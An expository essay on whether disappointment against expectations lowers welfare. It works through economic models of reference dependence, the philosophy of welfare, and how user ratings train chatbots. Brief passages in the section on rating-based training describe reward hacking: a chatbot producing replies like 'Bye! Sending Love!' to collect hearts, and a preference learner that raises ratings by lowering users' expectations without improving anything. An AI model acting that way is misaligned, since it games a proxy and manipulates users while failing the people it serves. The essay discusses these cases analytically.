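# Is disappointment relative to expectations a real loss of welfare?

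## One result, two expectations

Disappointment is the unpleasant feeling people have when an outcome is worse than they expected. Economists study it because it changes what people choose and how much they will pay. Philosophers ask whether someone who gets a decent result but feels let down has lost anything. The question now matters in practice too, because companies train AI systems on how satisfied people say they are.

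In an invented example, Ana and Ben receive the same result, which could be almost anything (a meal, a pay rise, an answer from a chatbot). With no expectations, either of them would value it at 6 on a ten-point scale. But Ana expected an 8 and rates it 3, while Ben expected a 4 and rates it 7. Since the result does the same for both of them, the four-point gap between their ratings must come from something else.

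*Reference dependence* by Collins retells a similar, older example from 1999 about Sally and Trish, who both usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally aims for 31 and Trish for 39, and both stop, very tired, at 35. Sally is pleased and Trish is not. A goal is a little different from an expectation, since Trish may have doubted that she would reach 39, but the arithmetic is the same, with Sally finishing four above her goal and Trish four below.

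### Reference points, gains and losses

In economics, a reference point is the level or distribution of outcomes against which a person feels an outcome as a gain or a loss. For a long time, economists usually took it to be the status quo, meaning whatever the person already had. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed recent expectations instead. They argue that an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 will feel a loss, even if the salary leaves her much richer than before. They also point out that if only the status quo mattered, a person who misses a concert she expected to attend would feel the same as someone who never expected to go, which seems wrong.

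In Kőszegi and Rabin's proposal, if Ana was unsure what she would get, her reference point is the whole spread of outcomes she thought possible. Someone who wins $50 from a gamble between $0 and $100 therefore feels it partly as a gain and partly as a loss. Reference points also lag behind beliefs. Someone who learns five minutes ahead that a long-expected $100 will not arrive adjusts her beliefs at once, but Kőszegi and Rabin assume that she still feels the loss five minutes later. A last-minute warning that the result is only a 6 would therefore do little to reduce Ana's disappointment.

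Kőszegi and Rabin then treat a person's utility as the sum of two parts. Consumption utility is the value an outcome has for her regardless of what she expected, here 6 for both people. Gain–loss utility is the value added or subtracted because the outcome is above or below her reference point. Ana's outcome is two points below hers, and Ben's is two points above his. Most economists who work with such models also assume loss aversion, meaning that shortfalls weigh more than equal surpluses. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, treat it as part of the theory's central intuition. The invented ratings fit this assumption, since Ana's is three points below 6 and Ben's is only one point above it.

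None of this settles whether Ana is worse off. O'Donoghue and Sprenger warn that by "preferences" they mean models that predict what people do, not what people would like to do. An economist can therefore include disappointment in a utility function because it improves the predictions, without taking a view on whether it counts toward Ana's welfare.

### What Ana's 3 could mean

Ana may think the result is poor. Judged quality is how good a person says a result is, as distinct from how she feels about it, and Ana's expectation of 8 may have lowered her judgment. Alternatively, she may see that the result is decent and use the 3 to express how let down she feels. Or the 3 may have nothing to do with expectations, because Ana gives low marks to everything and means by a 3 what Ben means by a 7.

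These are not hard to tell apart in conversation, which allows follow-up questions that a single number on a form does not. A friend could ask Ana how good the result would be for a stranger who had expected nothing. If she answers 6, her expectation has not affected her judgement, and the 3 reflected her feelings or her marking habits. If she answers 3, either her expectation has affected her judgement or she is marking low again.

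Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, found that marking habits vary a great deal. One person's 70 on a 0–100 happiness scale may be another person's 80. To measure such differences, they asked about 3,350 online workers calibration questions, such as how dark a circle is, which should have the same true answer for everybody. Two numbers per person described the answers well: a shifter (how high she marks in general) and a stretcher (how much of the scale she uses). Roughly three fifths of the variation in scale use carried over from one kind of question to another. Over a median gap of seven weeks, about half of the variance in the shifter and nearly nine tenths of the variance in the stretcher persisted. If Ana's shifter were four points lower than Ben's, that would explain her 3 without any disappointment.

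A simple remedy is to standardise the ratings by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by her standard deviation. *QoNext* (2025) did this with ratings from more than 70 people, who scored AI answers from 1 to 5 separately for overall impression, content quality and responsiveness. Asking about content separately is a sensible way to get closer to judged quality. But Benjamin and colleagues point out that standardising mixes up marking habits with real differences between people. Suppose Ana expects too much of everything. Her frequent disappointment lowers her average, so subtracting that average removes her disappointment along with her marking habits.

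People may also use a scale unevenly, so that the step from 3 to 4 represents a bigger change in wellbeing than the step from 7 to 8. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) tested this by experiment and re-estimated more than 40,000 coefficients from over 80 published papers on wellbeing. It found only mild unevenness, and the direction of effects hardly ever changed, but estimates of one effect's size relative to another's were unreliable. Loss aversion is a claim about such relative sizes, so ratings are probably more reliable for judging whether shortfalls hurt than for comparing the size of their effect with that of surpluses.

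*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 162 people each did three tasks with one of six language models. Beforehand, each person saw a web page that described the model accurately, oversold it as a stronger one or undersold it as a weaker one. People produced better work with stronger models, but the description made no significant difference to the quality of the work. An AI judge scored the work, and it agreed with human raters only modestly, though about as well as they agreed with each other. Over the session, people's impressions of the model rose or fell according to whether it had met their expectations, and the quality of their finished work did not predict the change.

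So far this fits Ana and Ben. But the people who read the inflated description began with higher opinions of the model than those who read the deflated one, and they still held higher opinions at the end, even after revising them downwards. In the invented example, Ana has high hopes and ends up with the low rating, but high expectations can evidently raise a rating too. The link between met expectations and changed impressions is also weaker evidence than the effect of the descriptions. Morabito and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random, whereas the link is between two things that the same people reported in the same session.

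### How ratings train a model

A preference learner is a system that infers what people want from their ratings or choices and acts to provide it. Chatbots trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback are the best-known current example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences, typically by asking which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

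In the common Bradley–Terry form of the reward model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. If Ana tends to give low marks, or expected too much, she will probably rate both answers lower, but her choice between them can stay the same. Comparisons therefore give some protection against differences in how people use rating scales and in what they expect.

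Reactions to a single answer give much less. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The reward model is a classifier that estimates the probability of a heart from the conversation and the reply. Its training examples are labeled 1 (heart) or 0 (none). Suppose Ana and Ben get the same reply in the same conversation and only Ben taps the heart. The labels conflict, and the best estimate for those two examples is one half. If people with high and low hopes are spread evenly over all kinds of question, this is only noise. But if people who ask about their health hope for more than people who ask for recipes, the classifier will underrate good answers about health.

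Han and colleagues treat the heart as a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. When they gave the heart a larger weight alongside helpfulness and safety, hearts rose by 28% in a live test. They also report that pushing too hard on the signal produced replies ending in lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which collect hearts without helping anyone. Another team at Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), was more cautious. In *CharacterFlywheel*, on AI characters for social chat, they found user reactions noisy even after heavy filtering and relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. They used the reactions only to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether she would carry on chatting, and they selected training examples using these predictions. They write that how to use such reactions well in reinforcement learning is still an open question.

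Another weakness of ratings is that few people leave them. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, a company study, Hong and Potteiger (2026) counted 537 ratings from 8,880 customer-service conversations at a consumer-goods firm, about 6%. They had a language model estimate satisfaction from the transcripts, and the average was 2.91 out of 5 over all conversations, against 3.62 for the conversations with a rating. Their own firm's product made the estimates, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. They also describe a single overall rating as compressing the agent, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort into one number. That number also reflects the customer's expectations. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and for someone like Ana it is unclear what it is a proxy for.

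### What would make Ana worse off

Whether Ana has lost anything depends partly on what welfare is. Philosophers use "welfare" and "well-being" to mean how well a person's life goes for that person, and usually divide theories of it into three families, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* does. Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the fulfilment of a person's desires, which requires that what she wants happens but not that she feels anything when it does. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person, and not only because they bring her pleasure or she wants them.

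For a hedonist, Ana's disappointment reduces her welfare to the extent that it is unpleasant. For a desire theorist, the answer depends on what Ana wanted, because a person can expect an 8 without caring much about it, or badly want one that she does not expect. On an objective-list theory, it depends on what the list contains.

Views on her disappointment itself fall roughly into three positions:

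- Ana's disappointment is a real loss. Gain–loss utility is part of how well things go for her, so she is worse off than Ben although the result is worth 6 to both.
- Ana's disappointment is a distortion. She has the same 6 that Ben has, and her expectation has bent her judgement of it. Once she sees the result clearly there is no loss left to count.
- Ana's disappointment is a learning signal. It registers a prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected, which is −2 for her and +2 for Ben. Its function is to move her expectation from 8 towards 6.

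The positions can overlap. Disappointment may be a useful signal and still hurt, and someone who feels let down may also misjudge the result.

A preference learner that receives Ana's 3 could respect her reference point by taking the 3 as a fair measure of how she fared and working to give her the 8 she expected. It could correct for the reference point by estimating what she would have said without any expectation, and record a 6. Or it could lower the reference point by leading her to expect less next time. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that, in their model, a lower reference point makes a person happier for the same outcome. A learner could then raise Ana's rating without improving anything it gives her.

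## Models in which disappointment enters utility

Economists began to include disappointment in their models of choice in the 1980s. In expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, a person gives each possible outcome a value, weights the values by their probabilities and takes the option with the highest total. The value of an outcome does not depend on what she expected beforehand, so a 6 has the same value for Ana as for Ben.

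Bell (1985), in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, pointed out that a person may be much happier winning $10,000 as the top prize in a lottery than getting it as the lowest prize. A later book version with the same title (1988) considers a gamble that pays $0 or $2,000 with equal chances. A person may gladly swap it for a sure $950, even though it pays $1,000 on average. The usual explanation is that the second thousand dollars is worth less to her than the first. Bell's explanation is that the swap removes any chance of disappointment, so the $50 she gives up is a kind of insurance premium.

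Bell meant the model to help people choose well as well as to predict their choices, whereas O'Donoghue and Sprenger use such models only for prediction. If good advice can include paying to avoid disappointment, then disappointment must be worth avoiding.

### The early models

In Bell's model the reference point is the average consumption utility of the gamble. If m(x) is the consumption utility of an outcome x and E is the average over all the outcomes, the value of getting x is

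m(x) + μ(m(x) − E).

The function μ converts the difference between outcome and expectation into gain–loss utility. In Bell's main example, μ consists of two straight lines, with a surplus of z adding ηz and a shortfall of z subtracting ηλz. Here η is the overall weight on gains and losses, and λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Loss aversion means that λ is greater than 1.

Suppose a person has an even chance of an 8 or a 4, with η = 1 and λ = 2. The average is 6. If she gets the 8, she is two points above the average and her utility is 8 + 2 = 10. If she gets the 4, she is two points below it and her utility is 4 − 4 = 0. The gamble is therefore worth 5 to her, and she should accept a sure 5.5 instead. Much less loss aversion than this is enough to explain the swap for $950. If consumption utility equals dollars, the $2,000 gamble is worth $1,000 − $500 × η(λ − 1), which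 is less than $950 whenever η(λ − 1) is above 0.1.

Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, used the same reference point but a different μ, which O'Donoghue and Sprenger point out has no loss aversion. A surplus pleases exactly as much as an equal shortfall hurts, but both effects grow faster than in proportion to their size. The even gamble between 8 and 4 is then worth its average of 6, because elation and disappointment cancel out. In lopsided gambles they don't cancel. Suppose, for illustration, that a surplus of z adds z²/10 and a shortfall of z subtracts z²/10. A 90% chance of 10 (and otherwise nothing) has an average of 9 but is worth only 8.28, since the rare failure is a shortfall of nine points. A 10% chance of 10 has an average of 1 but is worth 1.72. So somebody can be disappointment-prone in this sense and still buy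 lottery tickets.

Loomes and Sugden argued that people who take possible disappointment into account when they choose are rational. Such choices break the axioms of expected utility, but if disappointment is a real consequence of a choice, considering it is not a mistake.

Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, derived from axioms a model with one more parameter than expected utility, β. The reference point is the value of the gamble itself, after allowing for disappointment. That value and the disappointments depend on each other, but the equation has exactly one solution. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, describe the model as close to expected utility, except that outcomes below the gamble's own value get extra weight β, so it reduces to expected utility when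 β = 0. With β = 2 a disappointing outcome counts three times, and the even gamble between 8 and 4 is worth (8 + 3 × 4)/4 = 5.

Gul's model can account for the Allais paradox, a pattern of choice inconsistent with expected utility. In one version, many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with the chances of winning divided by four, so under expected utility the preference should not change. If β = 1 and consumption utility equals dollars, the 80% chance is worth about $2,667, which is less than the sure $3,000, but the 20% chance is worth $444 and the 25% chance $429, so the preference reverses. Somebody with an 80% chance of $4,000 expects a lot and would be very disappointed to get nothing, while somebody with a 20% or 25% chance expects little and would be less disappointed.

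### Kőszegi and Rabin's model

Kőszegi and Rabin wanted a model that would apply to shopping and work as well as to gambles. Their formula for a sure outcome c and a sure reference point r is

u(c|r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r)).

The form is nearly the same as Bell's. The differences lie in where r comes from and in what happens when r is uncertain.

Kőszegi and Rabin use a missed concert to argue against taking the status quo as r. Suppose the concert is worth 5 to each of two people, η = 1 and λ = 2. If both stay at home, the formula gives the person who counted on going a utility of 0 − 10 = −10, and the person who never thought of going a utility of 0. Conversely, a patient who was dreading a painful dental procedure feels a gain when it turns out to be unnecessary, although nothing about her has changed.

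They also argue that economists had been inconsistent about the status quo. When people turn down a bet, economists say that they dislike losing wealth they already have. When employees resent a wage cut, economists also call the cut a loss, although the employees are still getting richer every month. Using people's expectations as the reference point explains both cases. It also explains why a shopkeeper does not feel a loss when she sells her goods as expected, but does when a sale fails.

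μ depends on differences in consumption utility, so small things bring small disappointments. Kőszegi and Rabin's example is that people would more readily risk losing a paper clip than a $10 bill. In the general version, μ also flattens out, so going from one point short to two hurts more than going from seven to eight. When a simple calculation is enough, they drop this flattening and use Bell's two straight lines, as the calculations below do.

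An outcome can have several dimensions, and the model compares each with its own reference point. Suppose Ana expects an answer worth 4 for its accuracy and 4 for its clarity, and gets one worth 3 and 5. The total is the 8 she expected, but the missing point subtracts 2 and the extra point adds only 1, so her utility is 7. She can therefore be disappointed even when the result as a whole is as good as expected. Anyone using the model also has to decide what counts as a dimension. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a person who expected six ounces of one brand of orange juice and can have eight ounces of a nearly identical brand. If each brand were a separate dimension, the model would predict that she refuses, which is absurd. They recommend using whatever dimensions people experience as distinct, and they admit that this takes judgement.

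When the reference point is a spread of outcomes, the model weights the comparison with each one by its probability. If F is the distribution of outcomes and G is the distribution she expected, her utility is

U(F|G) = ∬ u(c|r) dG(r) dF(c).

O'Donoghue and Sprenger stress that in Bell's model, unlike Kőszegi and Rabin's, only the average of G matters. There, someone who expected a 6 for certain is in the same position as someone who thought an 8 and a 4 equally likely. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the second person, on getting a 6, feels a gain of two points and a loss of two points, each with weight one half. Because losses count double, her utility is 6 + 1 − 2 = 5.

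### Ana and Ben in the model

Ana expected an 8 and got a 6. With η = 1 and λ = 2, her utility is 6 − 4 = 2. Ben expected a 4 and also got a 6, so his utility is 6 + 2 = 8. If gain–loss utility is part of welfare, Ana is six points worse off than Ben even though they got the same result. These utilities are more extreme than the ratings of 3 and 7. Setting η = 0.5 and λ = 3 would reproduce the ratings exactly, but only if the ratings measured utility directly, which there is little reason to assume.

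In the first part of their Proposition 1, Kőszegi and Rabin generalize this comparison by showing that a lower reference point makes a person happier with the same outcome. This follows because μ increases with the difference m(c) − m(r), which is larger when r is lower. The same holds for an uncertain reference point if probability moves from better outcomes to worse ones. Lowering Ana's expectation from 8 to 4 would raise her utility from 2 to 8, the same increase she would get if her result improved from 6 to 8 and her expectation stayed at 8.

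Two things limit what follows from this. The proposition compares finished situations, and the model has no term for the moment when Ana learns that she should expect less (Kőszegi and Rabin added one in a 2009 model). The proposition also lets the reference point change independently of the outcome. In the rest of their paper it can't, because people expect what is actually going to happen to them.

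### Expecting what you will in fact do

A person's expectations depend partly on what she plans to do, and they also affect what she wants to do. Kőszegi and Rabin handle this circularity by looking for a personal equilibrium, which is a plan that is best for her to carry out once she expects to carry it out.

Their example is a shopper who values a pair of shoes at 1 and a dollar at 1, with shoes and money as separate dimensions. Suppose that η = 1, λ = 2 and the price is certain to be 1.2. If she expects to buy, buying gives her 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, with no gains or losses. Staying at home would give her 0, plus 1.2 for the unexpected saving, minus 2 for the loss of the shoes, which makes −0.8, so she buys. If she expects not to buy, staying at home gives her 0. Buying would give her −0.2, plus 1 for the unexpected shoes, minus 2.4 for the unexpected expense, which makes −1.6, so she stays at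 home. Both plans are personal equilibria, and with these values of η and λ, the same is true at any price between 0.67 and 1.5.

She can choose any plan that she will follow. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore assume that she picks the personal equilibrium with the highest utility as judged at the start, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. In this example, that is staying at home, since 0 is better than −0.2, so she does not buy shoes that cost more than they are worth to her.

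Proposition 3 generalises this. When there is no uncertainty about the options and μ consists of two straight lines, the preferred personal equilibrium is always the option with the highest consumption utility. Expecting that option is self-confirming, because switching to another would lower consumption utility and bring losses that outweigh any gains. No other plan is better from the start, because a sure outcome that she fully expects produces no gain–loss utility, so u(c|c) = m(c), while plans that involve randomising produce negative gain–loss utility. Loss aversion then changes neither her choice nor her welfare.

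So without uncertainty, people with accurate expectations would never be disappointed, and it would not matter whether disappointment counts as welfare. If Ana had known that she would get a 6, she would have expected a 6 and had a utility of 6. This result depends on her making the best plan, because in an ordinary personal equilibrium she might expect to buy the overpriced shoes and then buy them just to avoid feeling their loss.

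### Why uncertainty costs something

With uncertainty, calibrated expectations no longer protect her. Such expectations match the true chances of each outcome, so she expects the distribution she faces, and her expected utility at the start is U(F|F). In proving Proposition 3, Kőszegi and Rabin show that the gain–loss part of U(F|F) can never be positive. For any two possible outcomes, one better than the other, she is as likely to get the better one and compare it with the worse one as the reverse. The gain and the loss are the same size, but the loss weighs more, so each such pair makes a negative contribution.

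For the even gamble between 8 and 4, there are four equally likely combinations of what she gets and what she compares it with. The two in which these are equal contribute nothing. Getting 8 and comparing it with 4 contributes +4, and getting 4 and comparing it with 8 contributes −8. The average is −1, so the gamble is worth 6 − 1 = 5. For any gamble with two outcomes, the deduction is η(λ − 1) multiplied by both probabilities and by the difference between the outcomes.

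Bell's formula gives the same value. O'Donoghue and Sprenger show that the two models always agree about gambles with two outcomes, provided that μ is the same. With three outcomes they differ. The table compares the models for the even gamble and for equal chances of an 8, a 6 and a 4, both of which average 6.

| Model | Reference point | 8 or 4 | 8, 6 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | None | 6 | 6 |
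| Loomes and Sugden (no loss aversion) | Average consumption utility | 6 | 6 |
| Bell (η = 1, λ = 2) | Average consumption utility | 5 | 5.33 |
| Gul (β = 2) | The gamble's own value, disappointment included | 5 | 5.20 |
| Kőszegi and Rabin (η = 1, λ = 2) | Every outcome she thought possible | 5 | 5.11 |

The last model gives the lowest value for the second gamble because even the middle outcome involves some disappointment. A person who gets the 6 still knows that it could have been an 8.

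This limits how much good pleasant surprises can do. Ben's extra two points are real in the model, but because of loss aversion, someone with calibrated expectations cannot have gains that outweigh their losses on average. To stay two points ahead, Ben would have to keep expecting a 4 and getting a 6 without ever learning. Ana need not have made any mistake. Suppose she had a 90% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 6, knew this, and was unlucky. Her utility with the 6 is then 6 − 0.9 × 4 = 2.4, hardly better than the 2 she would have had if she had been certain of the 8.

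### The shopper who would rather the shop were closed

In another of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples, the same shopper faces two equally likely prices, 0 and 1/2. The shoes are worth 1 to her, so without gain–loss utility, buying at either price is a good deal, with an average surplus of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

She will certainly take the shoes if they are free, so she can't honestly expect to go without them. Could she plan to buy only if they are free? If that is what she expects and the price turns out to be 1/2, she will find that buying beats not buying by (1 + η)/2, whatever λ is. The plan collapses, and the only personal equilibrium is to buy at both prices. She therefore counts on having the shoes and is unsure only about the money. By the rule for two outcomes, with probabilities of one half and a distance of 1/2, the deduction is η(λ − 1)/8. Her utility is

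0.75 − η(λ − 1)/8.

At η = 1 and λ = 2 this is 0.625, so she is better off being able to buy the shoes. But the deduction grows with λ. At η = 1 and any λ above 7, her utility is less than the zero she would have had if she could not buy them, even though she makes the best choice at each moment.

Those values are high. Since consumption utility counts gains and losses equally, λ = 7 and η = 1 make her (1 + 7)/(1 + 1) = 4 times as sensitive to losses as to gains overall, while the conventional estimate is about two to one. With a ratio of two to one, she would need an η above 5, so that gain–loss utility far outweighed consumption utility. The example therefore works better as a proof of possibility than as a description of an ordinary shopper. But the mechanism does not depend on the extreme numbers. When she decides whether to buy, her expectations are already fixed, and she ignores the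 fact that her willingness to buy formed them.

Expectations also change what she will pay. Suppose she was almost sure the shoes would be free, the only other possibility was a prohibitive price, and the actual price is a surprise. With η = 1 and λ = 2, she will pay up to 1. If she had thought free shoes very unlikely, she would pay only up to 0.67. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect and connect it with car dealers who promise a very low price and raise it once the customer is used to the idea of having the car. This can backfire, because the low price also makes the higher one feel like a loss. In the model, then, other people can profit from moving someone's reference point, whether they raise her hopes or lower them.

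### Giving up hope to avoid losing it

In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin looked at choices that people make long before the outcome, such as buying insurance. By the time the outcome comes, the person has got used to her choice, so it determines both what she may get and what she expects. She should then pick the option with the highest U(F|F). They call this choice a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium. Bell, Loomes and Sugden, and Gul had in effect assumed the same timing for every choice.

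Someone who commits early has an advantage, because she can take into account how her choice will change her expectations. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that behaviour and welfare cannot diverge in this case. The shoe shopper with a very high λ would commit to not buying.

It also leads to odd choices. Suppose that Ana can have a sure 4, or a 4 with a one-in-ten chance that it becomes an 8. The second option can't turn out worse. By the two-outcome rule it is worth 4.4 − 0.36 × η(λ − 1). With η = 1 and λ = 2 that is 4.04, and she takes the chance. With λ = 3, which makes her twice as sensitive to losses as to gains overall, it is 3.68 and she refuses, because she would come to hope for the 8 and would probably not get it. Kőszegi and Rabin describe this as giving up a "fragile hope", and cite the psychologists' example of a prisoner for whom a small chance of release makes staying in prison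 harder to bear. If she had to decide only at the last moment, with her expectations already fixed, she would always take the chance.

Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, show that with η = 1, a person who commits early will sometimes prefer an option that is worse in every respect if λ is above 2, but never if λ is between 0 and 2. They note that many applications use values of λ of 2 or more. Gul's model never produces such choices.

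If disappointment is a real loss, Ana is protecting herself from something bad by refusing. If it isn't, she gives up a one-in-ten chance of four extra points and gets nothing for it. O'Donoghue and Sprenger report that economists generally find such choices unappealing in a model of how people ought to decide, although people do sometimes make them. That reaction counts somewhat against treating all of gain–loss utility as welfare, but not much against treating some of it as welfare, because with a small enough weight on gains and losses the odd choices disappear while disappointment still counts as a loss.

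In the 2007 paper, Kőszegi and Rabin also asked when disappointment is large enough to matter. They considered a person with wealth of about a million dollars and a μ that flattens out. If she anticipates an even gamble to win or lose $100 and can decide about it at the last moment, she will pay $48 to avoid it. If she already faces unavoidable uncertainty of about $1,000, she will pay only 56 cents, because the gamble barely adds to the gains and losses she will feel anyway. To avoid an even gamble to win or lose $500,000, she will pay between about $128,000 and $139,000 whatever she expected, because at that scale what the money can buy matters far more to her than how it compares with her expectations. In this version of the model, disappointment has its greatest relative influence on modest outcomes, which include most of the meals and chatbot answers that people rate.

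### New axioms for disappointment aversion

Kőszegi and Rabin did not derive their utility function from axioms. Gul derived his from a weakened form of the axioms for expected utility, but these did not mention disappointment and covered only gambles for money. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) gives axioms that do mention disappointment and cover outcomes of any kind, such as a rejected manuscript or an injury before a marathon, so they would also cover Ana's result.

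They begin by rewriting Gul's equation. The value v of a gamble is the point at which

expected elation = (1 + β) × expected disappointment,

where elation is the amount by which the outcome exceeds v and disappointment is the amount by which it falls short. In the even gamble with β = 2 and v = 5, the 8 is three points above and the 4 is one point below, and three is three times one.

The new axiom, disappointment hedging, concerns two gambles X and Y that a person likes equally, and a third gamble W that disappoints her in exactly the same circumstances as X. It requires that she like a half-and-half mixture of W and Y at least as much as one of W and X. Suppose that X gives 8 on heads and 4 on tails, that Y gives 4 on heads and 8 on tails, and that W is the same as X. Mixing W with X just gives X, which disappoints her on tails, but mixing W with Y gives a sure 6. Bellini and colleagues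 prove that a person satisfies this axiom and two more technical ones if and only if she follows Gul's model with β at or above zero. One of those two is that she never prefers a gamble with uniformly worse chances, which rules out the refusal of hope.

The axioms also give a simple way to measure β. An experimenter finds a sure outcome that lies halfway in utility between a good and a bad one, then raises the probability P of the good one until the person is indifferent between the gamble and the sure outcome. β is then (2P − 1)/(1 − P). If Ana is indifferent between a sure 6 and a 75% chance of an 8 (and otherwise a 4), her β is 0.5/0.25 = 2. The theory requires a person's P to be the same for every pair of outcomes, so an experiment could refute it.

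None of this guarantees that β measures a feeling. Bellini and colleagues prove that a person with β = 2 chooses exactly like someone who feels no disappointment but fears that an opponent may triple the odds of whatever event would hurt her most. In the even gamble, she would treat the 4 as 75% likely, which again gives a value of 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5. Masatlioglu and Raymond found a similar equivalence for Kőszegi and Rabin's model with early commitment. As long as a person in that model never chooses options that are worse in every respect, she chooses like someone with ordinary utility who distorts the probabilities. With η = 1 and λ = 2, the distortion turns an even chance of the better outcome into a one-in-four chance.

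Kőszegi and Rabin interpret their utility function as describing how people actually fare, though they have doubts about how closely it tracks well-being. This interpretation is plausible because disappointment is such a familiar feeling. But the person who sells the $2,000 gamble for $950 would make the same choices between gambles whether she was avoiding disappointment or was just pessimistic about her chances.

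## Philosophical arguments for counting disappointment

Choices alone cannot show that disappointment makes a person worse off, so philosophers have argued for that conclusion in other ways. The simplest argument starts from how disappointment feels.

### The feeling and the shortfall

Disappointment is unpleasant. Anything unpleasant is, to that extent, bad for the person who feels it. So Ana's disappointment is bad for her, and if she and Ben are alike in every other way, she is worse off than he is. Non-hedonists can also accept this hedonist argument, because it requires only that unpleasant feelings lower welfare to some extent. Anyone who accepts it should also count the pleasure Ana took in looking forward to an 8.

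The hedonist argument, however, applies only to the feeling of disappointment, not to the shortfall itself. Suppose Ana has written a book and expects 8,000 people to read it. Only 6,000 do, but her publisher never sends her the figures. She feels no disappointment, so by this argument the shortfall did not make her worse off. Now suppose that 8,000 people do read it, but the publisher mistakenly tells her that only 6,000 did. She is as disappointed as if it were true, and her disappointment is just as bad for her. Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, taken literally, counts a loss in the first case and none in the second, because it compares what she expected with what happened, not with what she believes happened. Anyone who uses the hedonist argument to justify gain–loss utility should therefore apply the formula to the outcome a person believes she got.

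If the unknown shortfall is also bad for Ana, then something can be bad for a person even if she never experiences it. Philosophers have debated this "experience requirement" mostly in connection with death, which Epicureans say cannot be bad for the person who dies. McMahan discusses the requirement in *Death and the Value of Life* and argues that the Epicurean argument fails. An example in Draper's *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death* (1999) supports the same conclusion. Draper would dread seeing a dear friend for the last time even if a spell would then erase all memory of her and someone new would immediately take her place.

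If Draper is right, a loss can be bad without being felt. But Draper uses "loss" only for the permanent removal of a benefit a person has already had, and Ana never had the other 2,000 readers. Economists call the shortfall a loss only because she expected those readers. The example of the friend doesn't support the idea that a shortfall like Ana's is bad if it is unfelt.

### Bentham on defeated expectations

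The English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham made the pain of disappointment a foundation of property law in *Principles of the Civil Code*, an idea now often called his disappointment-prevention principle. He observes that human beings, unlike animals, feel pleasure and pain about the future. Expectation lets them form a general plan of conduct and connects the separate moments of a life. Every injury to it therefore produces an evil of its own, which he calls the "pain of disappointed expectation". Bentham concludes that legislators, who should prevent pain, should make events conform to the expectations the law has created, as far as events depend on the law. He calls this security and considers it the principal object of the laws.

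Suppose two people have no field, one because he never had one and the other because the government has just taken his. Bentham holds that the government has harmed the former owner beyond leaving him without a field. He wrote that property is "nothing but a basis of expectation", a line that *Property's Morale*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, quotes as its epigraph.

Bentham says that every injury to expectation produces the pain of disappointment, and he makes no exception for unreasonable expectations. But he asks legislators to protect only those expectations "to which the laws have given birth". A man who expects to get his neighbour's field because he dreamed about it will be disappointed, but on Bentham's view legislators need not protect his expectation.

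Laws can also create expectations that nobody should protect. Where the law allows slavery, a slave owner can reasonably expect to keep his slaves, and abolition will disappoint him. Bentham can reply that the owner's pain counts, but the slaves' suffering is far greater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* explains that his principle of utility approves or disapproves of an action by its tendency to increase or reduce happiness. This is a good reply, but in making it Bentham would treat disappointment simply as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against others, which takes us back to the hedonist argument.

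Bentham's remarks about planning suggest another way an expectation can make someone worse off. Suppose Ana turned down an offer worth a 7 because she was counting on an 8. If she then gets a 6, she is a point worse off than if she had accepted, so she has lost consumption utility whether or not she feels let down. If Ana's low rating reflects a wasted opportunity of this sort, we can explain how her expectation made her worse off without gain–loss utility.

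### Nothing after a near-certain million

The Allais paradox, discussed earlier, is a pattern of choice that models of disappointment can explain. Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that the French economist Maurice Allais was arguing about how a rational person may choose, not describing how real people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives his lotteries in dollars. They are easiest to imagine as draws from an urn with 100 numbered balls.

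| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | $0 | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $5 million | $0 | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, but no set of utilities fits both choices. Preferring A to B requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), and preferring D to C requires it to be smaller. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, under which a person should ignore any balls that pay the same whichever option she takes. Without balls 12–100, A is identical to C and B to D.

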